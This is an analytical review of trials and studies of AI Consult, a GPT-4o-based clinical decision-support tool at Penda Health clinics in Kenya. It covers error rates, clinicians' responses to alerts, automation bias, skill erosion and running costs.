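An international panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read a random sample of records without knowing which group each came from. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the "number needed to treat", which here means how many visits need the tool to prevent one error, as judged by a physician reading the record. The term usually means how many patients must receive a treatment to prevent one bad outcome. The approximate error rates in the last column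 are calculated from the two reported figures.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error prevented | Error rate without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

Korom and colleagues project 22,000 fewer visits with diagnostic errors and 29,000 fewer with treatment errors across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper, but the later trial, in which OpenAI had no part, had results in the same direction.

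The physicians who rated the records often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. In the 1,387 cases that two physicians scored, their agreement was only "fair", between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the "errors" were therefore matters of opinion, but this is no reason to dismiss the result, because random disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller.

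A bigger problem for rollout is that the software did little by itself at first. In February, the induction month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which chance could explain. The 13% reduction came after Penda had made the tool faster and begun to coach clinicians, appoint champions in each clinic and show clinicians how they ranked against their peers. A health system that installs AI Consult without similar support for clinicians may get a result closer to February's.

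When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients did not respond, so even a significant difference would have been weak evidence.

A side finding shows that such outcomes can be hard to interpret. Patients who received medicines that a rater judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think that patients who got the medicine they wanted felt well looked after. If clinicians using the tool prescribe fewer needless antibiotics, more patients could therefore go to another pharmacy.

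### Better records or better care

AI Consult can check only what the clinician has typed, and a clinician can often clear a warning by typing more. By the end of the error study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Suppose two clinicians both ask a mother whether her baby is drinking normally, but only one writes down the answer. A physician reading the records will mark down the clinician who didn't for an incomplete history, even though both babies got the same care.

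The results suggest that some of the improvement came from fuller notes. The largest improvement was in history taking, which depends most on what the clinician writes down, and the smallest was in tests, which somebody has to order. But fuller notes cannot explain all of it, because the raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the tool group, and a prescription in Penda's EMR is an order as well as a record.

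Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the records, and the models' ratings showed a bigger improvement than the physicians' ratings did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1 and 19.1% according to o3. One explanation the researchers offer is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. An LLM had prompted clinicians to change their notes, and similar LLMs then graded those notes. Human graders are less exposed to this problem but not free of it, because Penda also ranked clinicians by how many of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert.

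Observing the visit is a more direct way to measure care. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a review, describes a Tanzanian study of another decision-support tool, ePOCT+, in which research assistants observed 450 consultations. Clinicians with the tool checked 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs, compared with 26% for those without it. People behave differently when someone is watching, but the observers saw what the clinicians did. None of the three studies of AI Consult measured care this way.

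### When the grader has met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader can matter. The study tested a different LLM tool at two private clinics in the Nigerian city of Kano between January and May 2025.

Each of 660 patients first saw a community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma focused on outreach and basic care. The worker wrote a care plan, received the LLM's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so nobody's care depended on the LLM. Research staff offered further tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The physician, who had also seen the test results, then judged the worker's two plans without knowing which was which. A software error had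 put the unassisted plan first until 25 February, so for these ratings the researchers used only the 491 patients seen later.

Health workers using the tool changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the tool had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with the LLM's comments, a difference that could easily be chance. Missing and wrong diagnoses were as common with the comments as without them. The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share that left out care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

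The effects on laboratory testing were mixed as well. After reading the LLM's comments, the workers dropped 30 malaria tests that were negative and one that was positive. In the positive case, the comments had said to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the worker deleted the test. Workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, which found one case of each. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, compared with one in 27 of those added, so the comments do not seem to have led workers to test the right people, although 27 tests are few to judge by. The share of patients whose plan had the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions barely changed.

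Three academic doctors then read the notes of 59 patients, chosen because the treating physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. These reviewers saw a clear benefit from the LLM, judging that it cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points from 63%, and the share that risked long-term harm by 8 points from 20%. For the same patients, the treating physicians saw the share of plans with an error fall by 4 points from 93%, a change that could again be due to chance.

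Most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more active treatment. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Alternatively, the physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work. The physicians' judgment is also an imperfect standard, since they failed to order tests for most of the anaemia that the screening found.

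Abaluck and colleagues examined why the comments did not help more. The LLM made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have taken it further away. The workers followed a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. Thin notes were part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's account of the symptoms and examination, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

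They conclude that current LLMs can modestly improve some aspects of care, but that the benefits are mixed. They also conclude that reviewing records can give "a very different picture" from laboratory tests or the judgement of someone who has treated the patient.

AI Consult may well do better than the Kano tool. Penda's clinical officers are trained to diagnose and treat on their own, whereas the workers in Kano would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The Kano workers also got the LLM's comments in one block, with no colours to show which mattered most. But the evidence of better care at Penda comes from physicians reading records, and in Kano that method produced the most favourable result.

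### From better care to better health

If care at Penda improved as much as the records suggest, the two Penda studies together give a rough idea of what patients could gain. In visits without the tool, physicians found a treatment error about 57% of the time, but only 2% of patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. Most of the errors therefore did no harm that the trial could detect.

If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the errors AI Consult prevents were as dangerous as the rest, 13% fewer errors would mean 13% fewer failures, or two or three fewer per 1,000 patients. Reliably detecting that difference would take a trial of about the size Bilal Mateen gave NPR, 139,000 patients. The true benefit could be smaller, because patients also get worse for reasons unrelated to the clinician. It could be larger if the tool is best at catching dangerous mistakes. In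 visits with a red alert about treatment, treatment errors fell by 18%.

This arithmetic holds only if health improves in proportion to care, which doesn't always happen. The World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist lists 28 practices, each supported by evidence of benefit. In a trial at 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India, coaches visited half of the facilities to help birth attendants use it. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports that after two months those attendants carried out 73% of the measured practices, against 42% at the other facilities. That is a much bigger change than anyone has claimed for AI Consult. Yet stillbirth, the early death of the baby, or death or serious harm to the mother occurred in 15.1% of births at the coached facilities and 15.3% at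 the others.

Semrau and colleagues reject the conclusion that the practices are useless. They suggest that some important ones improved too little and that skills, supplies and hospital care remained poor. For instance, attendants took blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, the drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure.

A later analysis of 3,274 births from the same trial, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, found that each extra practice performed was associated with 18% lower odds of the baby dying. Without the randomized comparison, this would have looked like good evidence that the programme saved lives. One possible reason for the conflict with the randomized result is that attendants complete more of the list when a birth is going well.

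Decision support for sick children ran into problems after the clinic visit. Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, studied 172 public clinics in India and Tanzania. Some received devices that measure oxygen in the blood, and some of the Tanzanian clinics also got software that guided clinicians step by step. Urgent referrals rose two- to fourfold. Deaths and late or unreferred hospitalizations did not fall, and among children over two months old they were slightly more common with the oxygen devices alone. Of the 30 children in that group whom clinicians urgently referred with dangerously low oxygen, nine reached a hospital, four were admitted and the researchers found a record of oxygen treatment for one.

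### Whether outcome trials are too much to ask

Agweyu and colleagues fairly point out that a measure tied to one disease misses most of what a general-purpose tool does, and that a trial counting deaths and hospitalizations has to be very large. They consider it an open question which main outcome a trial of such a tool should use. The UK Medical Research Council's guidance, *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, partly supports them by advising researchers to favour information that helps people make decisions over an exclusive focus on unbiased estimates of effect. If nobody can run the trial that sceptics demand, waiting for it amounts to rejecting the tool.

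But "infeasible" is too strong a word, because researchers have run trials this big. The childbirth trial enrolled 157,689 women and the trial by Beynon and colleagues enrolled 157,677 children, both more than Mateen's figure. Staff from PATH, which sponsored the AI Consult trial, co-wrote the paper on the children's trial. Such trials are slow, though, and enrolling the children took about 13 months and publishing the results another two years, which is a long time given how quickly LLMs change. Even then, the trial had too few serious events for precise answers, because these were much rarer than the researchers had expected.

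Choosing patients who are more likely to get worse makes a smaller trial possible. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports on 3,739 feverish children in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, whose clinicians used either e-POCT, the forerunner of ePOCT+, or an older electronic algorithm. With e-POCT, 43% fewer children had failed to recover by day 7. The improvement can't all be credited to the software, because e-POCT came with blood tests that the older algorithm lacked. Still, the trial found a clear benefit with less than half as many patients as the one at Penda.

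### More care instead of better care

Jonathan Chen, a physician and data scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that he is most excited about AI's potential to improve access to care, which the trial did not examine. He said that as AI improves, it could draft notes for health workers to edit, saving time and letting clinics see more patients, and could even talk to patients itself.

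This gain in access could matter more than anything the trial measured. An ordinary visit may help someone who would otherwise see nobody far more than a slightly better treatment plan helps someone already in the clinic. But Chen is describing a different product. AI Consult checks notes that the clinician has to write, and there is no sign that it saves time. The typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups of the 2026 trial, and in the error study clinicians with the tool spent about three minutes longer on each visit. A clinic could test a note-drafting tool fairly quickly by counting patients seen and measuring how long they wait. Until someone does, possible gains in access justify building and testing such tools, but not rolling out AI Consult.

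### What other cheap improvements had to prove

Health systems have no single standard for the evidence a clinical tool needs before deployment. According to Beynon and colleagues, the World Health Organization already recommends digital decision support to help clinicians follow guidelines, even though evidence that it improves outcomes is scarce. Penda adopted its own earlier reminders without a trial in patients. An advocate of AI Consult can reasonably ask why it should need stronger evidence than these tools did.

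Researchers often do require stronger evidence before wide use. The childbirth checklist costs little, and the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program*, reports "dramatic improvements" in adherence during a pilot in southern India. Its backers still tested whether it reduced deaths and complications. *Implementation science*, an article on what the journal of that name will publish, accepts measures of care as endpoints if evidence links the care to better health, and calls for a justification of any substitute. By that rule, a correct prescription for malaria would count, but a higher grade for a note would need further justification.

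ePOCT+ passed a double test that suits a cheap tool well. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, compared 20 Tanzanian clinics that used it with 20 that did not, over 44,306 consultations. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 23% of children with the tool and 70% without it. Cutting needless antibiotics is valuable in itself because it slows the spread of resistant bacteria, so the researchers only had to show that the children did no worse. They decided beforehand that the risk of a child failing to recover must not be more than 30% higher. The estimate was 3% lower, and the confidence interval ruled out anything above 10% higher.

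*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar fall in antibiotic prescribing in Rwanda, from 70.5% to 24.5%, and recovery was again no worse by the same 30% limit. That evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomize the health centres. Hospitalizations were also more common in the centres with the tool, perhaps because their patients were sicker to begin with.

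AI Consult comes close to passing the safety half of this test. The confidence interval for its adjusted odds ratio has an upper limit of 1.08, far below a 30% increase. But Agweyu and colleagues set no such limit in advance, and the unadjusted counts are compatible with an increase of about 40%. The evidence for the benefit half is weaker. The trial did not find better antibiotic decisions for fever, which would have been a benefit in their own right.

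## Whether clinicians catch the tool's mistakes and use its good advice

AI Consult gives suggestions, and a clinician decides whether to follow each one, so in theory the clinician can stop bad advice before it affects a patient. The case for rollout depends on this safeguard working, because GPT-4o is bound to give some bad advice and nobody has shown a benefit to patients large enough to outweigh much harm.

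Clinicians may accept the tool's bad advice, a tendency called automation bias. They may also ignore its good advice, either because they are sure they are right or because they see so many warnings that they dismiss them by habit. Pressing clinicians to follow the tool more often also makes them more likely to follow its mistakes.

At Penda, clinicians failed to use good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, partly because most of the advice was good. Judging by the record, they rejected bad advice less than half the time.

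### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

In the 2026 trial, the panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. Agweyu and colleagues report these ratings:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
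| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Of the alerts, 91.8% were safe and appropriate to some degree and 4.2% were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day, and by the end of the 2025 error study, about 35% of visits with the tool began with a red alert. At these rates, its clinicians would see roughly 15 unsafe or inappropriate red alerts a day, even though the rate per alert is low.

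Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged that 716 of these decisions (71.6%) were not clinically justified.

Most of the unjustified decisions, which made up 72% of the total, came from clinicians who had fully or partly followed good advice. Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so they had fully or partly followed the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel had rated safe and appropriate.

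The most likely explanation is that the panel expected clinicians to do everything a good alert recommended and marked them down for doing only part of it. For example, the totals would fit if the panel had faulted all 573 partial responses and 143 of the 232 refusals.

It is harder to tell whether the panel was right, because a clinician may skip a recommended test when the patient can't pay for it or has just had one elsewhere, and may not write down the reason. In the Kano study, physicians who had met the patients saw much less benefit in an LLM's suggestions than academics who read the notes. But unrecorded reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 decisions. Agweyu and colleagues accept that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect on patients.

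### How often bad advice reached the final notes

The record review covers version 1, the one with the button. Physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%), and rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine, in 54 cases. In 37 cases, the model failed to mention a serious condition that the clinician should have considered.

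Clinicians seemed to adopt the harmful advice in their final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. In one of these cases, a clinician prescribed antibiotics inappropriately on the tool's advice. Penda's quality team checked later records and incident reports and found that the advice had harmed none of the 115 patients, although the team might not have heard about patients who went elsewhere.

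Some mistakes were easy to catch. The model once expanded "FGC" in a clinician's notes as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition", an error no clinician is likely to act on. A plausible prescription for the wrong drug is more dangerous because it doesn't look like a mistake.

Agweyu and colleagues compare the 58% with a figure of 22% for beneficial advice and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. The 22% needs some unpacking. The numerator is 118, the number of visits in which the clinician's first notes contained a risk and the model's advice led the clinician to reduce it. (The paper's abstract says that clinicians fully removed the risk in all 118, but the results section gives 67 fully and 51 partly.)

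The paper describes the denominator of the 22% figure as the visits in which the model gave beneficial advice, but the figure doesn't match that description. It matches 118 out of the 547 visits in which the first notes raised a safety concern. It also matches 118 out of 538, the sum of those 118 visits and the 420 in which the clinician carried on with a risky plan. In 58 of those 420, the reviewers did not find that the model had given helpful guidance, so those visits don't belong in the denominator the paper describes. Leaving them out gives 118 out of 480, or 25%.

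The gap between 58% and 25% is still wide, but the two figures measure different kinds of behaviour. Clinicians had to change something to use good advice, perhaps after they had already explained the plan to the patient. Bad advice could reach the final notes without any change if it agreed with what the clinician had already written.

The researchers re-examined the 37 major cases and found that many were judgement calls and most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. One reviewer had supplied 10 of the 37. The 58% figure therefore probably overstates how often the tool led clinicians into new mistakes, although this audit did not cover the 78 minor cases.

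Much of the gap may reflect inertia. In 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. That is better than actively obeying the tool, but it is still a problem for a tool meant to catch mistakes, because a clinician who has made a mistake and asks for a check may come away more confident in the mistaken decision.

AI Consult's advice reduced a risk in 118 visits, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. These counts don't show whether the harms avoided were as serious as the harms introduced.

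The 7.8% and 58% figures also come from a review that included only visits in which the clinician had chosen the long "comprehensive" answer. According to Obong'o and colleagues, clinicians chose it in 15% of all requests to version 1, and some said they saved it for complex cases or for learning. Version 2 gives short answers and checks every visit, so neither figure applies to it directly.

### Why bad advice is hard to reject

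Experiments confirm that doctors follow wrong advice even when they know better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

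These falls are much larger than anyone should expect in a clinic. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But the experiment shows that experience reduces automation bias without removing it, and Penda's clinical officers have less training than radiologists.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, is closer to Penda's situation because it used an LLM. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Those given advice with serious errors planted in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those given advice without planted errors. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training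 helps, but it does show that training doesn't fully protect clinicians from being misled. Penda's warning to its clinicians that the tool could make errors was sensible but probably not enough.

This problem may not be unique to machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. A clinical officer with a mistaken senior colleague would face a similar problem, but one flawed prompt can repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it.

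*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence from real care on the other side. It reports a randomized trial in which researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of assisted physicians from those of unassisted ones. This suggests that there was little copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot. At Penda the notes did change, so we can infer little about AI Consult from this result.

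### What a green check mark means

When the tool misses a problem, clinicians have no warning to check. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined the same images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

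For AI Consult, Korom and colleagues compared the colour of the last check in each part of a visit with physicians' ratings of the record. They included visits without the tool, for which the software ran the same checks but hid the results. The percentages show how often the physicians found an error:

| Part of the visit | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
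| History taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours are informative for history, diagnosis and treatment, but almost uninformative for tests. A green check mark also does not mean that the plan is correct. After a green check mark, the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of visits and a diagnostic error in a fifth, though some of these errors were matters of opinion, since the raters often disagreed with each other.

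Nobody has tested whether the check mark makes clinicians less careful. A trial could test this by showing some clinicians a neutral symbol instead, which would mean only that the tool has finished its review.

### Why good advice goes unused

Approval of the tool is a poor guide to its use. With version 1, clinicians gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the answers they rated, according to Obong'o and colleagues, yet the record review found that most consultations of the tool left the notes unchanged. (Clinicians rated only 31% of answers, and may have skipped the ones that did not interest them.)

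Doctors elsewhere have also gained little from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 US physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

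Automatic alerts don't depend on clinicians asking for advice, but they risk causing alert fatigue. Penda tried to limit this by reserving red alerts for problems with a high probability or severity of harm. Yellow alerts cover an uncertain middle range. Penda set the colours through definitions and examples in the prompt, which it adjusted after testing, rather than through a numerical threshold.

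Software faults can cause fatigue too. In early testing, the tool treated acknowledging a red alert as leaving a field, so it checked the clinician's unfinished notes again and could produce another red alert. Engineers had to break this loop before the tool was usable. After launch, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything, and another said that the advice kept changing.

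### How Penda got clinicians to respond

Penda tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the visit was still red at its last check. If the clinician fixes the problem, the next check usually turns yellow or green. Penda used the hidden checks to calculate the rate for clinicians without the tool as well.

At the start of the error study, the rate of unresolved alerts was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. Korom and colleagues suggest that when the rate is high, clinicians may not see the alerts, see them without reading them, or read them and disagree. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, which made disagreement a less plausible explanation.

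Some of the reasons clinicians didn't use the tool's advice were practical. The system had slowed down as more clinicians used it, so answers arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left the room, so a warning about a prescription could appear when the patient already had the medicine. Penda sped up the software, used clinic champions and peer rankings, and coached these clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

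The rate then fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it, though the figures can't show which of Penda's measures worked. The improvement was also uneven. The best tenth of clinicians went from leaving about 20% of visits in red to almost none, while the worst tenth slipped back towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged, and a health system that reported only its average could miss them.

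Pushing the rate of unresolved red alerts towards zero is risky because the measure counts every one as a failure, even when the clinician was right to reject it. If about 4% of red alerts are unsafe or inappropriate, a clinician who clears all of them will eventually follow bad advice or reword the notes until the warning goes away. Penda would do better to have a physician review a sample of both rejected and accepted alerts, and to praise clinicians for rejecting the bad ones.

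### The two deaths in the 2025 error study

Sofi, a doctoral researcher at Virginia Tech, wrote in iAfrica that following the tool's alerts could have prevented both deaths, and that clinicians ignored several red alerts in one case. The paper by Korom and colleagues describes the deaths differently.

A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who did not have AI Consult. The hidden checks produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

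The other was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen whose clinician did have the tool. Several red alerts recommended reassessing the baby's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the baby died early in the induction period, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. The software may have failed to show the alerts, rather than the clinician deciding not to follow them.

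The deaths were among 12 patient safety reports filed during the study, five from the group without the tool and seven from the group with it. Reviewers concluded that AI Consult had not caused harm in any of them. In three cases from each group, they thought the alerts could have prevented or reduced the problem if the clinician had seen and followed them. In three other cases from the group with the tool, it failed to suggest a safer course. One of these patients received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

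Such alerts look more impressive in hindsight than they are. Almost half of all visits without the tool began with a hidden red alert, so reviewers would expect to find red alerts in two or three of any five such visits, whether or not anything went wrong. The specific advice about the young adult's heart and lungs is better evidence than the alert's colour. Twelve reports are far too few to compare the groups, especially since staff had to notice a problem and file a report for it to be included.

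### Harms too rare for the trial to find

The 2026 trial found no serious harm caused by AI Consult among 4,693 patients whose clinicians had it. A simple calculation shows how much risk could remain. If the tool seriously harms a proportion p of patients, the probability of seeing no such harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

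p ≈ 3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 4,693 ≈ 0.00064

The trial's result is compatible with anything from no serious harm to serious harm in about 1 in 1,600 patients. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, so the upper limit would mean roughly 250 cases a year at Penda alone. The true number is probably much lower, but the trial can't establish that. Researchers would have to follow 300,000 patients with the tool and find no cases to bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000.

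Even this calculation favors the tool, because it assumes that reviewers recognized every harm the tool caused, including any that followed a misleading green check mark. It also doesn't cover the emergency patients whom the trial left out.

None of this is unique to AI. Trials of new drugs also miss rare side effects, so someone has to keep checking for them after the drug goes on sale.

### Losing skills or gaining them

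Clinicians can catch the tool's mistakes only if they stay good at medicine. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The most cited evidence on whether using AI affects clinicians' skill comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their centres introduced such software. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study compared two three-month periods without randomization, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall. *Bridging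 the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill.

AI Consult may be less likely to erode clinicians' skills than software that points them to the answer. Clinicians enter their own findings and decisions before the tool comments on them, so they still have to think first. But a comment on the history can hint at the diagnosis before the clinician has written one, which makes this protection only partial.

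Korom and colleagues found signs that clinicians learned to avoid some problems before the tool pointed them out. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among those without it, the share with hidden red alerts stayed at 45–50%, so changes to the prompt can't explain the fall. It is less clear whether clinicians became better at medicine or better at writing notes that don't trigger GPT-4o's alerts, and their notes did get longer.

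Staff interviews are also mixed. Eight of the people Obong'o and colleagues interviewed said version 1 helped them learn, and thirteen said it reduced the time they spent seeking second opinions from colleagues. One interviewee said clinicians used to go from room to room to ask each other for advice. Using the tool instead saves time, but a colleague can examine the patient and notice something missing from the notes, and both clinicians may learn from the conversation. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence on the tool, and found little research on what happens when clinicians lose access to such tools.

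The 2026 trial may already have the data to test whether clinicians learn from the tool or come to depend on it, because some of its control clinicians had probably used version 2 for up to 11 weeks in the error study and then lost access to it. Researchers could compare the physician panel's grades for these clinicians with its grades for control clinicians who had never had version 2. Higher grades for the former users would suggest lasting learning, and lower grades would suggest dependence. With only 51 control clinicians, the comparison could detect only a large difference, and 11 weeks may be too short for skills to fade. But it would cost almost nothing, since the panel has already graded the records.

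## What the tool costs beyond four cents a patient

OpenAI's GPT-4o costs four cents to run for an average patient. That figure excludes the record system, the computers and the staff that AI Consult needs. Penda already had most of these, so keeping the tool switched on is cheap there. A clinic starting from paper records could pay well over ten times as much per visit. Even at a low price, the tool is good value only if patients benefit.

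### How the researchers arrived at four cents

OpenAI charges separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model writes (output). OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, a page for developers, lists prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The record review of version 1 gives average token counts, so anyone can redo its sum. A typical request had 670 input tokens and 364 output tokens:

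(670 × $2.50 + 364 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0053

That is about half a cent. Multiplying by the 1,469 visits gives $7.81, exactly the total that Agweyu and colleagues report.

The actual bill was probably a little higher. The researchers assumed one request per visit, but clinicians sometimes pressed the button more than once, and the model produced 1,880 answers in all. If the extra answers were of average length, the total was about $10. The price also fell partway through the period. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted on 6 August that a new release of GPT-4o cost 50% less for input and 33% less for output than the May release. At the old prices, a request in July would have cost about 0.9 cents.

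Version 2 costs about eight times as much per patient as version 1, mainly because it calls the model more often. In the 2025 error study, Korom and colleagues counted 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits with the tool, or about 7.5 per visit. At four cents per patient, each call costs about half a cent, almost the same as in version 1.

But the half cent covers different things in each version. In version 1, about two thirds of it went on the model's long answers. Version 2 gives short answers but has long instructions, which the EMR has to resend with every call because each call starts a new conversation. The instructions for checking vital signs alone include rules for different ages, definitions of the three colours and several worked examples. A call with 1,700 input tokens and 100 output tokens, for example, would cost 0.53 cents. OpenAI charges half price for input it has recently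 processed, which may reduce the cost of repeating the instructions.

Agweyu and colleagues describe the tokens in each consultation as "used" in one place and "generated" in another. If they counted only what the model wrote, the four-cent figure would be too low. They seem unlikely to have done so, because four cents would then buy over 500 tokens per answer, far more than the model needs to give a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

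At four cents a patient, Penda's 400,000 visits a year come to $16,000. This is OpenAI's price for the tokens, before any credits Penda may have had.

### Whether the tool pays for itself

In the 2026 trial, spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71 per patient with AI Consult and $3.85 without it. After adjustment for clinicians and clinics, the difference was 15 cents (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). Agweyu and colleagues point out that this saving exceeds the cost of the model and suggest that such tools can produce net savings "at the operational level". They add that this conclusion may change when the total cost of ownership is included, meaning everything an organisation pays to have and run the tool.

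On the central estimate, Penda's patients and their insurers would save $60,000 a year on antibiotics, while the model would cost $16,000. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the savings would barely cover the cost of the model.

The researchers chose this analysis after the trial. They compared spending on several categories of medicine and found little difference in most of them. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, although each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The published interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.006, which would remain significant after a strict correction for about eight comparisons but not for 20. The saving is therefore worth checking in the next trial, but too uncertain to base a budget on.

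It is also unclear what changed. The trial found no difference in how well clinicians used antibiotics for fever. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that there may have been a small effect that was detectable across all patients but not in the smaller group with fever, or that clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs. Either would save money, but only prescribing fewer antibiotics would also slow the spread of resistance.

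Even if the saving is real, the clinic may not receive it. In the error study, 57% of visits with the tool were insured and patients paid cash for the other 43%. When a clinician prescribes a cheaper antibiotic, the insurer or the patient keeps the difference, while Penda pays for GPT-4o. Penda also runs its own pharmacies, so it could lose income from the antibiotics it no longer sells. A public health service that buys medicines and gives them out free is in a better position, because it would keep any savings as well as pay for the tool.

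The comparison covers only medicines. AI Consult also recommends tests and referrals, which can raise spending, sometimes for good reasons. Any saving on diabetes screening would be tiny, because clinicians tested only 18 fewer at-risk patients with the tool than without it across the whole trial (74 versus 92).

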